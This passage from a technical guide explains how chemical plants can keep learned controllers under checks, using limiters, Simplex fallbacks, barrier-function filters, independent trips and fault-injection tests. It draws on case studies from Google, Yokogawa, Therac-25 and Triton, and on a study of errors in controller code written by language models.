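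A network can also send setpoints (target values) to a conventional controller. Suppose the reactor's network sends a target pressure instead of setting the feed and cooling itself. A limiter keeps the target between 5.5 and 6.5 bar and lets it change by at most 0.1 bar a minute. A conventional pressure controller then moves the valves. If the network sends a target of 20 bar, the limiter passes on at most 6.5 bar. If the network sends nothing for ten seconds, the limiter returns the target to 6 bar.

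Engineers have to trust the limits, the conventional controller and its transmitter, but they don't have to trust the network. In return, they give up any gain outside the permitted range. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component until it merely mimics the limiter; the plant then gains nothing from the network.

Fixed limits can also miss dangerous combinations. For example, the network might send feed and cooling setpoints that are each within their limits while the vessel is too cold for the reaction to keep up with the feed. Unreacted material builds up, then reacts all at once when the vessel warms. For this reason, TR 5469 describes limits on outputs as usually unsuitable for processes whose state responds slowly to commands.

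Google adopted this kind of design in its data centres in 2018. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and selected the best one that met a list of safety constraints. The local control system then checked that action against its own constraints before carrying it out. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including the removal of low-confidence actions, an automatic return to a neutral state and conventional rules as a backup. The improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months. The engineers had accepted smaller savings for greater safety by keeping the system within a narrow operating range.

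*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is a more detailed follow-up with more modest results. It describes tests of a similar system on a university's cooling plant and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its actions which ones earn the highest reward, in this case the lowest energy use. The learned and conventional controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The 2018 and 2022 percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 2022 team tuned the conventional controllers before the tests.

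In the trials, the controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. A limiter can guarantee the first kind because software can discard any action that breaks a rule. It can't guarantee the second kind, which depends on a prediction. The controller discarded an action if the predicted reading plus a margin for uncertainty was over the limit, and it kept to these constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Occasional violations are tolerable when they leave an office slightly too warm for an hour, but not when they put a vessel over its pressure limit.

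Luo and colleagues also found that their early models often ignored the controller's settings and predicted energy use from the other readings alone, because the old controller had used nearly the same settings all the time. The predictions looked accurate, but the models had not learned what effect changing the settings would have. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. Any plant that trains a model on its own records should check for the same fault.

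*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, though the safeguards would be the same for either. It also doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used there.

### When a limiter becomes a safety function

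A limiter reduces demands on the trip, and a project may want to count that reduction in its layer-of-protection analysis. Suppose 0.1 of the reactor's 0.8 demands a year come from ordinary failures, such as a stuck control valve, and 0.7 come from the network. A limiter that stops nine in ten of the network's dangerous outputs cuts the total to 0.17 demands a year. The required PFD then rises from 6.25 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.9 × 10⁻³, so SIL 2 is enough, and a trip with one transmitter and two valves would meet the target.

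But the vessel's safety then depends on the limiter. If someone widens its range during a busy week, the demand rate can return to 0.8. With the cheaper trip, the vessel would then burst about once in 50,000 years instead of the tolerated once in 200,000. In an ordinary control system, an engineer may be able to make that change in a minute, without a formal review or a test afterwards. The limiter may also run on the same controller as the software that receives the network's output, so one fault could disable both.

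To claim the factor of ten, the company has to build and assess the limiter as a safety function of at least SIL 1. The limiter needs its own specification, locked settings, proof tests, and hardware separate from both the network and the trip. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) derives the general rule from IEC 61508. If developers show that the learned component and its monitor are sufficiently independent, they can treat the learned component as not safety-related, but the monitor then has to meet the full SIL originally assigned to the learned component.

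A safety calculation can also come to depend on a limiter without anyone noticing. If the limiter halves the maximum feed, the pressure may never rise faster than 0.05 bar per second, and someone may propose moving the trip point from 8 to 8.5 bar to avoid false trips. The calculation behind that proposal is correct only while the limiter works. A permanent restriction in the feed pipe would be a better basis for the change, because software can't alter it.

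An ordinary limiter is still worth installing because it reduces the number of demands, but the company can claim that reduction only if the operating record shows it. By the rule of three used earlier, supporting a figure of 0.17 would take about 18 years without a demand.

### Direct control with a fallback controller

Some processes need quicker or more complicated adjustments than a conventional controller can make, so the network has to move the valves itself. Engineers can then add a monitor and a simpler, conventionally engineered fallback controller that takes over when the monitor rejects the network. This is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple, verifiable one.

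The monitor must act while the fallback controller can still recover. A limit placed just below the trip point is therefore too late. At the reactor, the fallback controller shuts the feed control valve and opens the cooling fully. The monitor checks the pressure once a second and the valves take five seconds to move, so the pressure can keep rising for six seconds. Material already in the vessel then adds up to 0.3 bar. (The trip's designers allowed 0.8 bar because the trip can't count on cooling.) Measurement error takes another 0.2 bar. To stay below the trip point of 8 bar, the monitor must hand over at or below this pressure:

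switching pressure = 8.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 6 × rate of rise = 7.5 − 6 × rate of rise

| Rate of rise | Highest safe switching pressure |
|---|---|
| 0.02 bar per second | 7.38 bar |
| 0.05 bar per second | 7.20 bar |
| 0.10 bar per second | 6.90 bar |

A monitor that waited until 7.8 bar would act too late to prevent a trip if the pressure were rising at the fastest rate. The pressure would be on course to reach 8.7 bar, and although nobody would be hurt, the trip would have to stop the plant at 8 bar.

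The rate used in the formula has to account for what the network might do before the next check. A measured rate of 0.02 bar per second reflects the network's previous commands, and the network could open the feed fully just after a check. If nothing prevents that, the monitor has to assume 0.1 bar per second and switch at 6.9 bar every time. Limiting how fast the feed may change restores some of the lost operating range. If the rate can grow by only 0.01 bar per second before the next check, the monitor can wait until 7.32 bar when it measures 0.02 bar per second. These figures assume that the reaction doesn't speed up by itself. If it can, the monitor also needs a model of the temperature.

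Engineers also have to decide when the network may take over again. If it took back control as soon as the pressure fell below the switching point, the two controllers could alternate for hours. A sensible rule is to wait until the pressure has been normal for some time and an operator has reviewed what happened.

This design depends on the monitor, the switch, the fallback controller, and the transmitter and valves they use. It loses little performance while the network works well, except above the switching pressure. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe how aviation engineers divide the assurance work in such a design. On a scale from A, the strictest, to E, the monitor might need level A and the complex function only level C. They add that this allocation assumes losing the function is less serious than getting a wrong output.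 That assumption holds for a reactor that can stop safely, but not for a balancing robot.

In another aviation pattern, there is no separate monitor, and the main function detects its own failure, withdraws and alerts a backup. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this suits learned components, because such components have trouble recognising their own errors. Checking for unfamiliar inputs helps, but according to TR 5469, simple bounds on each instrument's readings are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when there are many instruments. At the reactor, a monitor based on pressure has the advantage of responding to a bad command whatever caused it.

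TR 5469 describes three architecture patterns, which engineers can use separately or together: a conventional backup, a supervisor that restricts the controller's actions, and several learned components whose outputs are combined, for example by voting. Voting does the least to keep learned components out of the safety argument. One plant's records may lack some rare events, and three networks trained on them would share that gap, so TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data and sensors.

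### Direct control in chemical and gas plants

The ENEOS Materials controller has the longest published record of the systems described here. It runs a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional control had not kept the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

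The automation company Yokogawa, which supplied the software, trained it on a simulator built from design information for the plant, then owned by JSR (Yokogawa, 2022). Engineers compared the software's behaviour with past and live plant data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. The software then controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours) from 17 January 2022. The existing interlocks stayed in service, and the companies had planned how to respond if the software malfunctioned.

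After almost a year of operation, the owner formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control, and stable operation while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. In 2026 an ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa user conference that the system had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Fixed rules limited its outputs, and operators could switch it off and return to conventional operation.

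This is good evidence that a learned controller can run a real column for years, but weaker evidence about safety. The supplier published or sponsored all of these accounts, and none reports how many times the interlocks had to act. Even four years without a demand on them would support an upper limit of only about 0.75 demands a year. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version went into service in April 2022, so the record may cover more than one network. The 40 per cent saving is relative to manual control, not to a working conventional controller.

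The same customer story shows how hard it is for a person to act as the monitor. During the 35 days, operators phoned their managers several times to ask whether they could stop the software, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They couldn't easily tell a clever move from a dangerous one. The fallback also relied partly on operators, because conventional control had never handled these two valves well. Operators who no longer adjust the valves every 15 minutes may lose skill, so the plant should have them practise.

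Yokogawa (2025) announced a newer, larger installation, in which several coordinated learned controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies trained the controllers on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5 per cent less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

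At Fadhili, the learned controllers work through the plant's control system so that the plant's existing safety functions still apply. That is the right arrangement, but Yokogawa didn't mention in its announcement whether anyone recalculated the demand rate on those functions.

### A safe region computed at every step

A Simplex monitor either accepts the network or replaces it. A filter based on a control barrier function makes smaller corrections. The barrier function, h, is a number calculated from the state of the plant. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands that keep h from falling too fast:

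dh/dt ≥ −k × h

If this always holds, h can never reach zero, because it shrinks at most exponentially. For the reactor, a simple choice is h = 7.5 − p, where p is the pressure in bar. The condition then limits how fast the pressure may rise:

rate of rise ≤ k × (7.5 − p)

With k at 0.1 per second, the filter lets the pressure rise by at most 0.1 bar per second at 6.5 bar, 0.05 at 7 bar and 0.01 at 7.4 bar. The reactor can't exceed 0.1 bar per second, so the filter never intervenes below 6.5 bar. If the network's command at 7 bar would raise the pressure by 0.08 bar per second, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that gives 0.05. The network stays in control and can work closer to the limit than it could with a monitor that switches at a fixed pressure of 6.9 bar.

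A larger k restricts the network less, but it can permit states from which the fallback controller can't recover. With k at 0.2, the filter would allow the pressure to rise by 0.1 bar per second at 7 bar, but at that rate the fallback controller needs to take over by 6.9 bar. With a delay of six seconds, k has to stay below one sixth.

The filter needs an accurate model of how much each feed setting raises the pressure. If the catalyst is more active than modeled, the filter allows too much feed. The simple version also assumes that feed affects pressure immediately. In a real reactor, h would have to include the pressure that material already in the vessel can still produce, which nobody measures directly. Engineers therefore have to verify the model, an estimate of the vessel's contents, and software that finds a suitable command in time, which is much more work than verifying a limiter.

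Engineers compensate for doubts about the model with wider margins, which reduce the performance advantage. TR 5469 describes the resulting regions as typically conservative and notes that the method doesn't actively bring a process back towards safer conditions. It therefore suggests using the barrier function to trigger a switch to a conventional controller, which results in a Simplex design with a better switching condition.

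The research institute Fraunhofer IKS tested a combination of such measures for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to move a workpiece without hitting a person who reached into its workspace. The researchers surrounded the learned motion planner with protective, monitoring and checking measures based on TR 5469, and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining them all increased it further. In some scenarios, the measures stopped the robot even though the planner would have finished safely without them. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable, but its project page gives no percentages.

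The project was a simulation in which the envelope kept the planner's movements reasonable, which is a control function, and also kept the arm away from a person, which is a safety function. On a real machine, the part of the envelope that protects people would have to reach the required performance level, or a certified scanner would have to replace it.

### What independence requires

In all four designs, the trip limits the damage only if the network's failures can't affect it. ISO 13577-4, the standard for protective systems on industrial furnaces, requires the protective system's sensors to be independent of the process control system (ISO, 2023). The two systems may exchange operating information only if this can't compromise the protection. The standard also requires safety software in a programmable controller to be locked against unauthorised and unintended changes.

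For the reactor, independence has consequences for each part of the trip.

| Part | Arrangement at the reactor | What could go wrong if the trip shared it with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Three trip transmitters, each with its own connection to the vessel | A transmitter stuck at a low reading makes the network add feed and hides the rising pressure from the trip |
| Logic | A separate safety controller with locked software | An update or overload on the control side delays the trip |
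| Final elements | Two shutdown valves that the network can't move | A control valve stuck open causes the upset and also prevents the shutdown |
| Power and air | Loss of either closes the shutdown valves | A fault that keeps the solenoids energised holds the valves open after a trip command |
| Data links | A one-way copy from the safety controller to the control system | A command from the control side changes the trip point or starts a bypass |

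Sharing sensors with the trip is the most tempting saving, because the trip transmitters are usually the best instruments on the vessel. A one-way copy of their readings lets the network use them without affecting the trip electrically. But if the network controls the pressure from those readings alone, a blocked connecting line can both cause an upset and stop one of the trip's channels from detecting it. The network should therefore control the pressure using its own transmitter and use the copied readings only for comparison.

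The furnace standard bans data buses in a protective system wired entirely from certified devices, but permits safety-rated buses under the other two methods it allows. ISO also requires the reset to be a safety function in its own right and limits the number of resets within a given time. This limit is useful in a plant with a learned controller, because repeated resets can hide the fact that the controller keeps causing trips.

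### Therac-25: when software replaced the interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had no learned components, but its history is one of the strongest arguments for keeping the safety function independent of the controller. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a detailed investigation in 1993.

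The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which had to be in place before the beam came on. On the earlier Therac-20, independent hardware circuits prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of which came from older models.

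One of the faults appeared when an operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds. Part of the software missed the change, so the machine could fire the strong beam with no target in place. Investigators later found the same fault in the Therac-20's software, where it had only blown fuses and tripped breakers because hardware circuits stopped the beam.

The older software's years of safe use were misleading because the interlocks had been correcting its mistakes. A learned controller's record can mislead in the same way. A reactor may run for five years without an accident because the network is good or because the trip activated four times. A manager who sees only the accident figures could conclude that the trip is unnecessary. Counting the demands on the trip distinguishes the two explanations. On the Therac-20, each blown fuse was such a demand, and investigating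 them properly might have exposed the fault before the Therac-25 injured anyone.

### A monitor that uses learned outputs

The usual rule is that information from a learned component never enters the safety system. Bansal and colleagues challenge this rule with Synergistic Simplex, an architecture for self-driving cars. An earlier version, Perception Simplex, pairs a learned driving system with a conventional obstacle detector that uses lidar, a laser distance sensor. Engineers can prove which obstacles the detector will find at which distance, and from that calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the detector has no lane information, so the car brakes for harmless objects beside the road.

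Synergistic Simplex adds a link in each direction between the safety layer and the learned planner. Through one, the safety layer sends the violated constraint to the planner, which may propose a new action. The car carries out that action only if the safety layer verifies it. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes. The proof requires that the check never passes an unsafe action and that there is always a safe action that leaves the car in a state where another safe action exists. This is the same as the switching condition in Simplex.

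The more controversial link lets the safety layer use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The proof allows this if the learned function that the safety layer uses exchanges no data with the function the layer is guarding against. Lane detection qualifies because it exchanges no data with the learned obstacle detection. A preprocessing step that feeds obstacle detection doesn't qualify, because one fault there could cause errors in both the learned detector and its monitor. Under this condition, if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works, the car is as safe as it was under Perception Simplex.

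The team tested this link in a driving simulator with ten runs for each configuration, and made the learned system miss a parked obstacle.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
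| Synergistic Simplex, with lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulator, the link from the safety layer to the planner let the car complete 29 of 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane.

The improvement from one completed route to seven shows how much strict separation can limit performance. But the tests assumed working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection. If both learned functions fail, the new link makes an accident more likely. Suppose that a lane fault alone causes an accident with probability 0.3, an unguarded obstacle fault does so with probability 0.8, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. With both faults present, these invented figures give an accident probability of 0.3 for Perception Simplex, 0.58 for Synergistic Simplex and 0.86 for the learned system alone. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal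 and note that neither architecture guarantees safety in this case.

How often both functions fail together is therefore crucial. The proof's condition doesn't determine this, because it rules out a path from one function to the other but not a common source that feeds both. In the tests, both functions belonged to one learned driving system that processed the same camera and lidar data. Glare or an unfamiliar road could cause both to fail at once, which is a common-cause failure in the same sense as for the reactor's transmitters.

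The argument also carries over poorly to a process plant. A car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, so Bansal and colleagues can treat it, like the brakes, as something that has to work. The reactor is safe without a learned estimate. If its trip used a learned estimate of the vessel's composition to raise the limit from 8 to 8.5 bar, a wrong estimate would delay the trip. The estimate would then be part of the safety function and would have to meet that function's SIL. The reactor's safety controller can still send its trip point and current readings to the network over the one-way link without creating this problem, and the network can use them to stay away from the limit.

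## Checking that the separation is real

The drawings show the invented reactor's network and its trip sharing only a one-way data link. An assessor must check whether the plant matches the drawings, and whether the network can influence the trip in ways no drawing shows, for example through the operators.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates major-hazard sites. Its undated technical guidance page, *Control systems*, defines independence as a system's ability to act alone, without depending on or being influenced by other protective measures, control systems or common utilities. The page, which is old enough to describe parts of IEC 61508 as drafts, classes the use of learning systems for direct process control as novel and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks. HSE tells its inspectors to expect independence between control and safety wherever it is reasonably practicable,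 even for safety functions of low integrity.

### Drawing the paths

The check is easier to start from the trip than from the network, because the trip has few parts. For each part, the assessor lists everything that could change its behaviour, including the process, power, air, data and the people who maintain it. The assessor then traces each influence back to either the network or something the network can't affect. In a second search, the assessor traces forward from everything the network sends out, such as valve commands, screen displays and files. If a path turns up in only one search, a drawing is probably out of date.

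Each path needs a claim specific enough for a test to disprove, such as "No message from the control side can change the 8 bar trip point" rather than "The network is isolated." A technician can test the first claim by sending a message to change the trip point and checking whether it changes.

| Path | How it shows | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared transmitter | The same instrument is on the input lists of both the trip and the network | A separate transmitter for control |
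| Shared valve | The trip closes the valve that the network adjusts | Separate shutdown valves |
| Shared power or air supply | A disturbance in one supply reaches both systems | Separate supplies, or tests showing that every disturbance leads to the safe state |
| Shared data network | Heavy traffic on the control side slows the safety controller | A one-way link |
| Write access to trip settings | A test message from the control side changes a setting | Locked settings and no return channel |
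| Common engineering workstation | One computer or login can change both the network and the trip | A dedicated computer for the trip, and a key switch on the safety controller that blocks changes |
| Operators who rely on the network's display | In a drill, they wait for the display before acting | Trip readings on a separate panel, and regular drills without the display |
| Alarm limits tuned by the network | The log contains changes that no person approved | Fixed limits for alarms that warn of a hazard |
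| New operating conditions | Recent data fall outside the range for which engineers validated the trip | Operating limits that the network can't change |

The assessor should also look for missing protection by asking, for each accident in the plant's hazard study, what would stop it if the network sent the worst possible commands. If the plant relies only on the network not sending them, the network has become a safety function without anyone deciding that it should. HSE gives a similar example from batch production, where the control system measures out reagents and the wrong quantities could cause an unintended reaction. The site then needs a sufficiently reliable safeguard other than the control system.

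### What one shared transmitter does to the calculation

Assume that the company has built the reactor's limiter as a SIL 1 safety function. The trip then faces 0.17 demands a year and needs only one pressure transmitter and two shutdown valves, which give it a PFD of 2.53 × 10⁻³. With the relief valve failing once in 100 demands, the layer-of-protection analysis gives the frequency of a burst vessel:

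0.17 × 2.53 × 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year

That is within the tolerated 5 × 10⁻⁶. To save an instrument, the project then lets the control system use the trip's transmitter too.

This transmitter has 0.00438 undetected dangerous failures a year. If it sticks below the true pressure, the control system adds feed to correct a shortfall that doesn't exist, and the trip doesn't detect the rise. Only the relief valve remains:

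0.00438 × 1 × 0.01 = 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

This is almost nine times the tolerated frequency. The limiter doesn't help, because it restricts the target pressure and the fault is in the reading. Running proof tests twice as often would improve the calculated PFD but leave the real risk almost unchanged, because the failure starts the accident itself instead of staying hidden until a demand. Some failures may leave the reading at a level that causes no upset, but even if only half of the failures cause an upset, the vessel bursts almost five times as often as the company tolerates.

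Sharing a trip transmitter with the control system does less harm in the SIL 3 design, which has three trip transmitters, no credited limiter and 0.8 demands a year. If the shared transmitter sticks, the other two can still trip the plant. The remaining problem is a common cause that disables all three.

| Trip transmitters | Transmitter used for control | Burst vessels per year | Compared with the tolerated frequency |
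|---|---|---|---|
| One | Separate | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 times |
| One | The trip's own | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 times |
| Three | Separate | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 times |
| Three | One of the trip's three | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Just over 1 |

The same rule applies to people. According to Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, HSE refuses to count an operator's response as a protective layer if the operator relies on the control system's sensor and alarm, uses the final element of another layer, or has other demands on their time.

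### Dependent-failure analysis

A dependent-failure analysis is a search for everything that makes two supposedly independent systems fail together, including common causes and cascading failures, in which one system's failure spreads to the other. Morikawa and Matsubara trace the requirement for sufficient independence to clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508-2. They recommend looking for both kinds of failure with a failure mode and effects analysis, a table that lists how each part can fail and what follows, and then removing the underlying causes.

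The reactor trip closes its valves when it loses power or air, but this protects only against the loss of a shared supply. A voltage surge can damage the electronics of both systems, and water in the air line can corrode both solenoid valves until they no longer release. Switching off the supply and watching the valves close therefore tests only the response to a lost supply. HSE also advises against running independent systems through the same multicore cable.

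Four separate transmitters can also fail from a common cause. Suppose 5 per cent of the failures of the network's own transmitter also affect the three in the trip, perhaps because a technician calibrates all four with the same faulty gauge. This adds 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ burst vessels a year, nearly half the tolerated frequency, although the drawings show no shared instrument. The layer-of-protection analysis has no term for these shared failures, which is equivalent to assuming they never happen. Using a control transmitter of a different make, calibrated at a different time with a different gauge, is a cheap precaution.

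A spare control computer offers little protection against bad commands. Kenexis points out that a control system with a hot standby, a second processor ready to take over, does not count as redundant under the standard. At the reactor, the standby would run the same network on the same readings and send the same bad command.

### Paths through people and the process

The network's display may show a predicted pressure beside the measured one. If the prediction is usually right, operators may come to watch it instead of the measurement. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and other agencies, warns that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI misses. It suggests training them to check AI outputs against other sensors. An assessor can ask to see a simulator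 drill in which the display freezes at a normal value while the pressure rises.

Alarm tuning is harder to notice. Suppose software raises the reactor's alarm limit from 7 to 7.6 bar because most alarms at 7 bar settled without action. In a slow upset, with pressure rising by 0.005 bar per second, this cuts the operators' time between the alarm and the trip from 200 seconds to 80. The layer-of-protection analysis doesn't change, because it gives the alarm no credit. But the operators will prevent fewer demands on the trip than they did before.

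The network can also move the process into conditions the trip wasn't designed for. The 8 bar trip point allows for a further 0.8 bar from material that keeps reacting after the feed stops. If the network cools the vessel to improve the yield, more unreacted material may collect and add 1.2 bar instead. In the worst case, the pressure then reaches 10.4 bar and the relief valve opens. To prevent this, the trip point would have to come down to 7.6 bar. Engineers can find this problem before an upset occurs by comparing the last few months of temperatures, feed rates and compositions with the range in the trip's validation report.

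### Commanding the worst outputs

A fault-injection test deliberately introduces faults to see whether the safety function still works. Waiting for the network to do something dangerous would take too long, so engineers replace it with a small test program that can send any command through the same connections. Fenn and colleagues describe five guidewords for software failures that also work as a plan for these tests.

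| Guideword | What the test program does | The reactor passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Opens the feed fully and shuts off the cooling | The feed stops within 10 seconds of the pressure reaching 8 bar |
| Omission | Sends nothing | Conventional control takes over and the trip remains available |
| Commission | Tries to change the trip point, start a bypass and reset the trip | Nothing changes, and the attempts appear in a log |
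| Early | Orders feed after a trip, before anyone has reset it | Both shutdown valves stay closed |
| Late | Sends old commands, then a flood of messages | The trip still responds within 10 seconds |

The assessor should ask for a test that sends the worst commands while one fault is already present, such as a trip transmitter stuck at 6 bar or a shutdown valve held open. The SIL 3 design tolerates either fault, and the test shows whether the installed equipment does too.

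Engineers should run the first of these tests without live reactants. They can start by connecting the real safety controller to a simulated reactor, in which the pressure should peak at no more than 9.8 bar if the transmitters read correctly. They can then repeat the test on the plant with an inert gas in the vessel, while technicians pump up the pressure at the transmitters. HSE wants proof tests to run from end to end, including the lines that connect the sensors to the process, and under the conditions expected at a trip. If that would be dangerous, the site has to explain how else it would find failures that appear only under those conditions.

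At the reactor, such a test could expose a gap in the specification. The safe state is "feed stopped, cooling on", but the trip only closes the feed valves, so the test program can keep the cooling valve shut after a trip. The vessel doesn't burst, because the trip point already allows for a loss of cooling, but the plant isn't in its specified safe state. The trip could also switch off a solenoid on the cooling valve, so that the valve springs open whatever the network commands.

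These tests use the worst commands the connections can carry, so the results remain valid for later versions of the network as long as the connections and the process stay the same. They don't measure how often the network makes mistakes.

### When a language model writes or checks the trip logic

A language model can influence the trip without running in the plant if engineers use it to write or review the trip's code. IEC 61508 covers this in its rules for support tools, which fall into three classes. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the finished code. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can miss an error but can't introduce one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can directly or indirectly end up in the safety system.

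A language model that writes trip code belongs in T3, and one that only reviews it belongs in T2. Both classes need documentation that clearly defines the tool's behaviour, and an assessment of how the tool could fail and how far the project relies on it. For T3, the developer also needs evidence that the tool does what its documentation describes. Without that evidence, the developer has to control the effects of the tool's errors by other means.

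A compiler can meet these demands because a language definition determines what correct output is. A language model that turns an English request into code has no comparable definition, and a new version may answer the same request differently. In practice, that leaves the last option, treating the output as a draft from an unqualified author and checking all of it.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, measured how often language models write controller code with errors that checks would need to catch. They tested eight models on 301 tasks in Structured Text, a common language for programmable controllers, using four methods of generating code. These controllers repeatedly read their inputs, run the program and update their outputs, a cycle called a scan. The team compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Of 9,632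 attempts, 84 per cent compiled but only 72 per cent behaved correctly in every scan.

When the models wrote code directly, 87 per cent of the programs were correct if the reference program had no more than 20 lines, compared with 49 per cent if it had more than 80. Trip logic is often short, but some of the errors involved things a trip depends on. Among 157 wrong programs the team classified, 25 had faults in timing or call order, and 15 handled resets or priorities wrongly.

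Many of these errors were temporary, so checking only the outputs at the end of a test would have missed 98 of the 157. A trip program could have the same kind of fault if it closed the feed valves at 8 bar but reopened them when the pressure fell. A test that stopped once the valves had closed would miss the fault.

Having a model test its own work helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues had each model write five versions of each program and a set of tests, repaired versions that didn't compile, and picked the version that did best on the tests. This raised the share of correct programs from 75 to 83 per cent. They also rebuilt SemaPLC, which verifies its programs before accepting them, but six of the 75 programs it accepted were wrong.

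The tasks involved general control code, not safety functions, and several of the models were already old when tested. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better. But even at a 99 per cent success rate, one program in a hundred would be wrong, and reviewers would still have to find it.

The reactor's trip is simple enough to test every combination of inputs and states. Each of the three transmitters can read above the limit, read below it or report a fault, which makes 27 combinations. The trip may or may not be active already, and someone may or may not be pressing the reset button, so there are 108 cases. A test rig can run all of them quickly and then run timed sequences for the repair timer and the latch. Someone who hasn't used the model for this work should write down the expected results from the specification.

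### Triton and connected safety systems

Between May and September 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton in a refinery's safety system, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, which summarises an indictment. Prosecutors allege that it was meant to keep the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Instead, it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. The indictment doesn't name the site, but Hart Energy reported that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that others had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex.

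The shutdowns show the value of a design that stops the plant when it detects a fault in itself, but they are not evidence that the system could resist an attack. Malware that caused no such fault might have stayed hidden until the plant needed the safety system. Julian Gutmanis, a consultant who helped the plant respond, said in an interview summarised by WaterISAC, an information-sharing group for water utilities, "We knew that we couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems."

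A PFD doesn't cover a cyber attack, because an attacker can disable the trip and then choose when to cause the demand. As HSE (2019) pointed out, an attack can affect the control system and the safety system directly, so several layers can fail at once. At the reactor, only the relief valve would remain, and it is worth having partly because it contains no software.

Triton did not involve machine learning. But a learned controller usually needs a steady supply of plant data, and often a connection to the supplier who retrains it. Installing one can therefore open new routes to the safety system, even if the controller itself works perfectly.

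IEC 62443, the international standard series for the security of industrial control systems, addresses such routes by grouping equipment with the same security needs into zones and defining the communication paths between them, called conduits. No other connection between zones should exist, so the assessor can check the actual cables against the list of conduits. *IEC 62443*, an online guide to the series, warns that the standard's security levels, numbered 1 to 4, are not equivalent to SILs. According to Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a supplier's white paper, HSE is moving from its own cyber security guidance to this standard.

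The reactor would have one zone for the trip and its programming computer, one for the control system, and one for the server that runs the neural network. Readings leave the trip's zone through a data diode, which can physically send data in only one direction, typically because it has a light source at one end and a detector at the other. A firewall can also enforce one-way flow, but someone can change its settings. Training data leave the plant in a similar way. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out like this because it gives the AI system no lasting access to the plant. A new version of the neural network comes back as a file, which the plant's own staff check, test and install.

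A data diode doesn't protect against a technician's infected laptop or against commands the network is permitted to send to the control system. It also rules out remote support for the trip system. HSE distinguishes remote access that only monitors the plant from access that can operate it or change its software, and expects a site to justify its need for any remote access.

### When a change reopens the hazard analysis

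Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole learned system after any retraining, because nobody can work out in detail what the change affects. The trip needs no new validation if its connections and the possible process conditions have not changed.

| Change | What the plant has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining with the same inputs, outputs and operating limits | Validation of the network, and the case for the demand rate |
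| A new operating region, feedstock or catalyst | The hazard study, the trip-point calculation and the validation of the trip |
| A new input, output or data connection | The search for paths, the dependent-failure analysis and the fault-injection tests |
| More demands than the specification allows | The layer-of-protection analysis |

A process change counts even if the software stays the same, so whoever approves a new catalyst has to know that the network depends on the old one.

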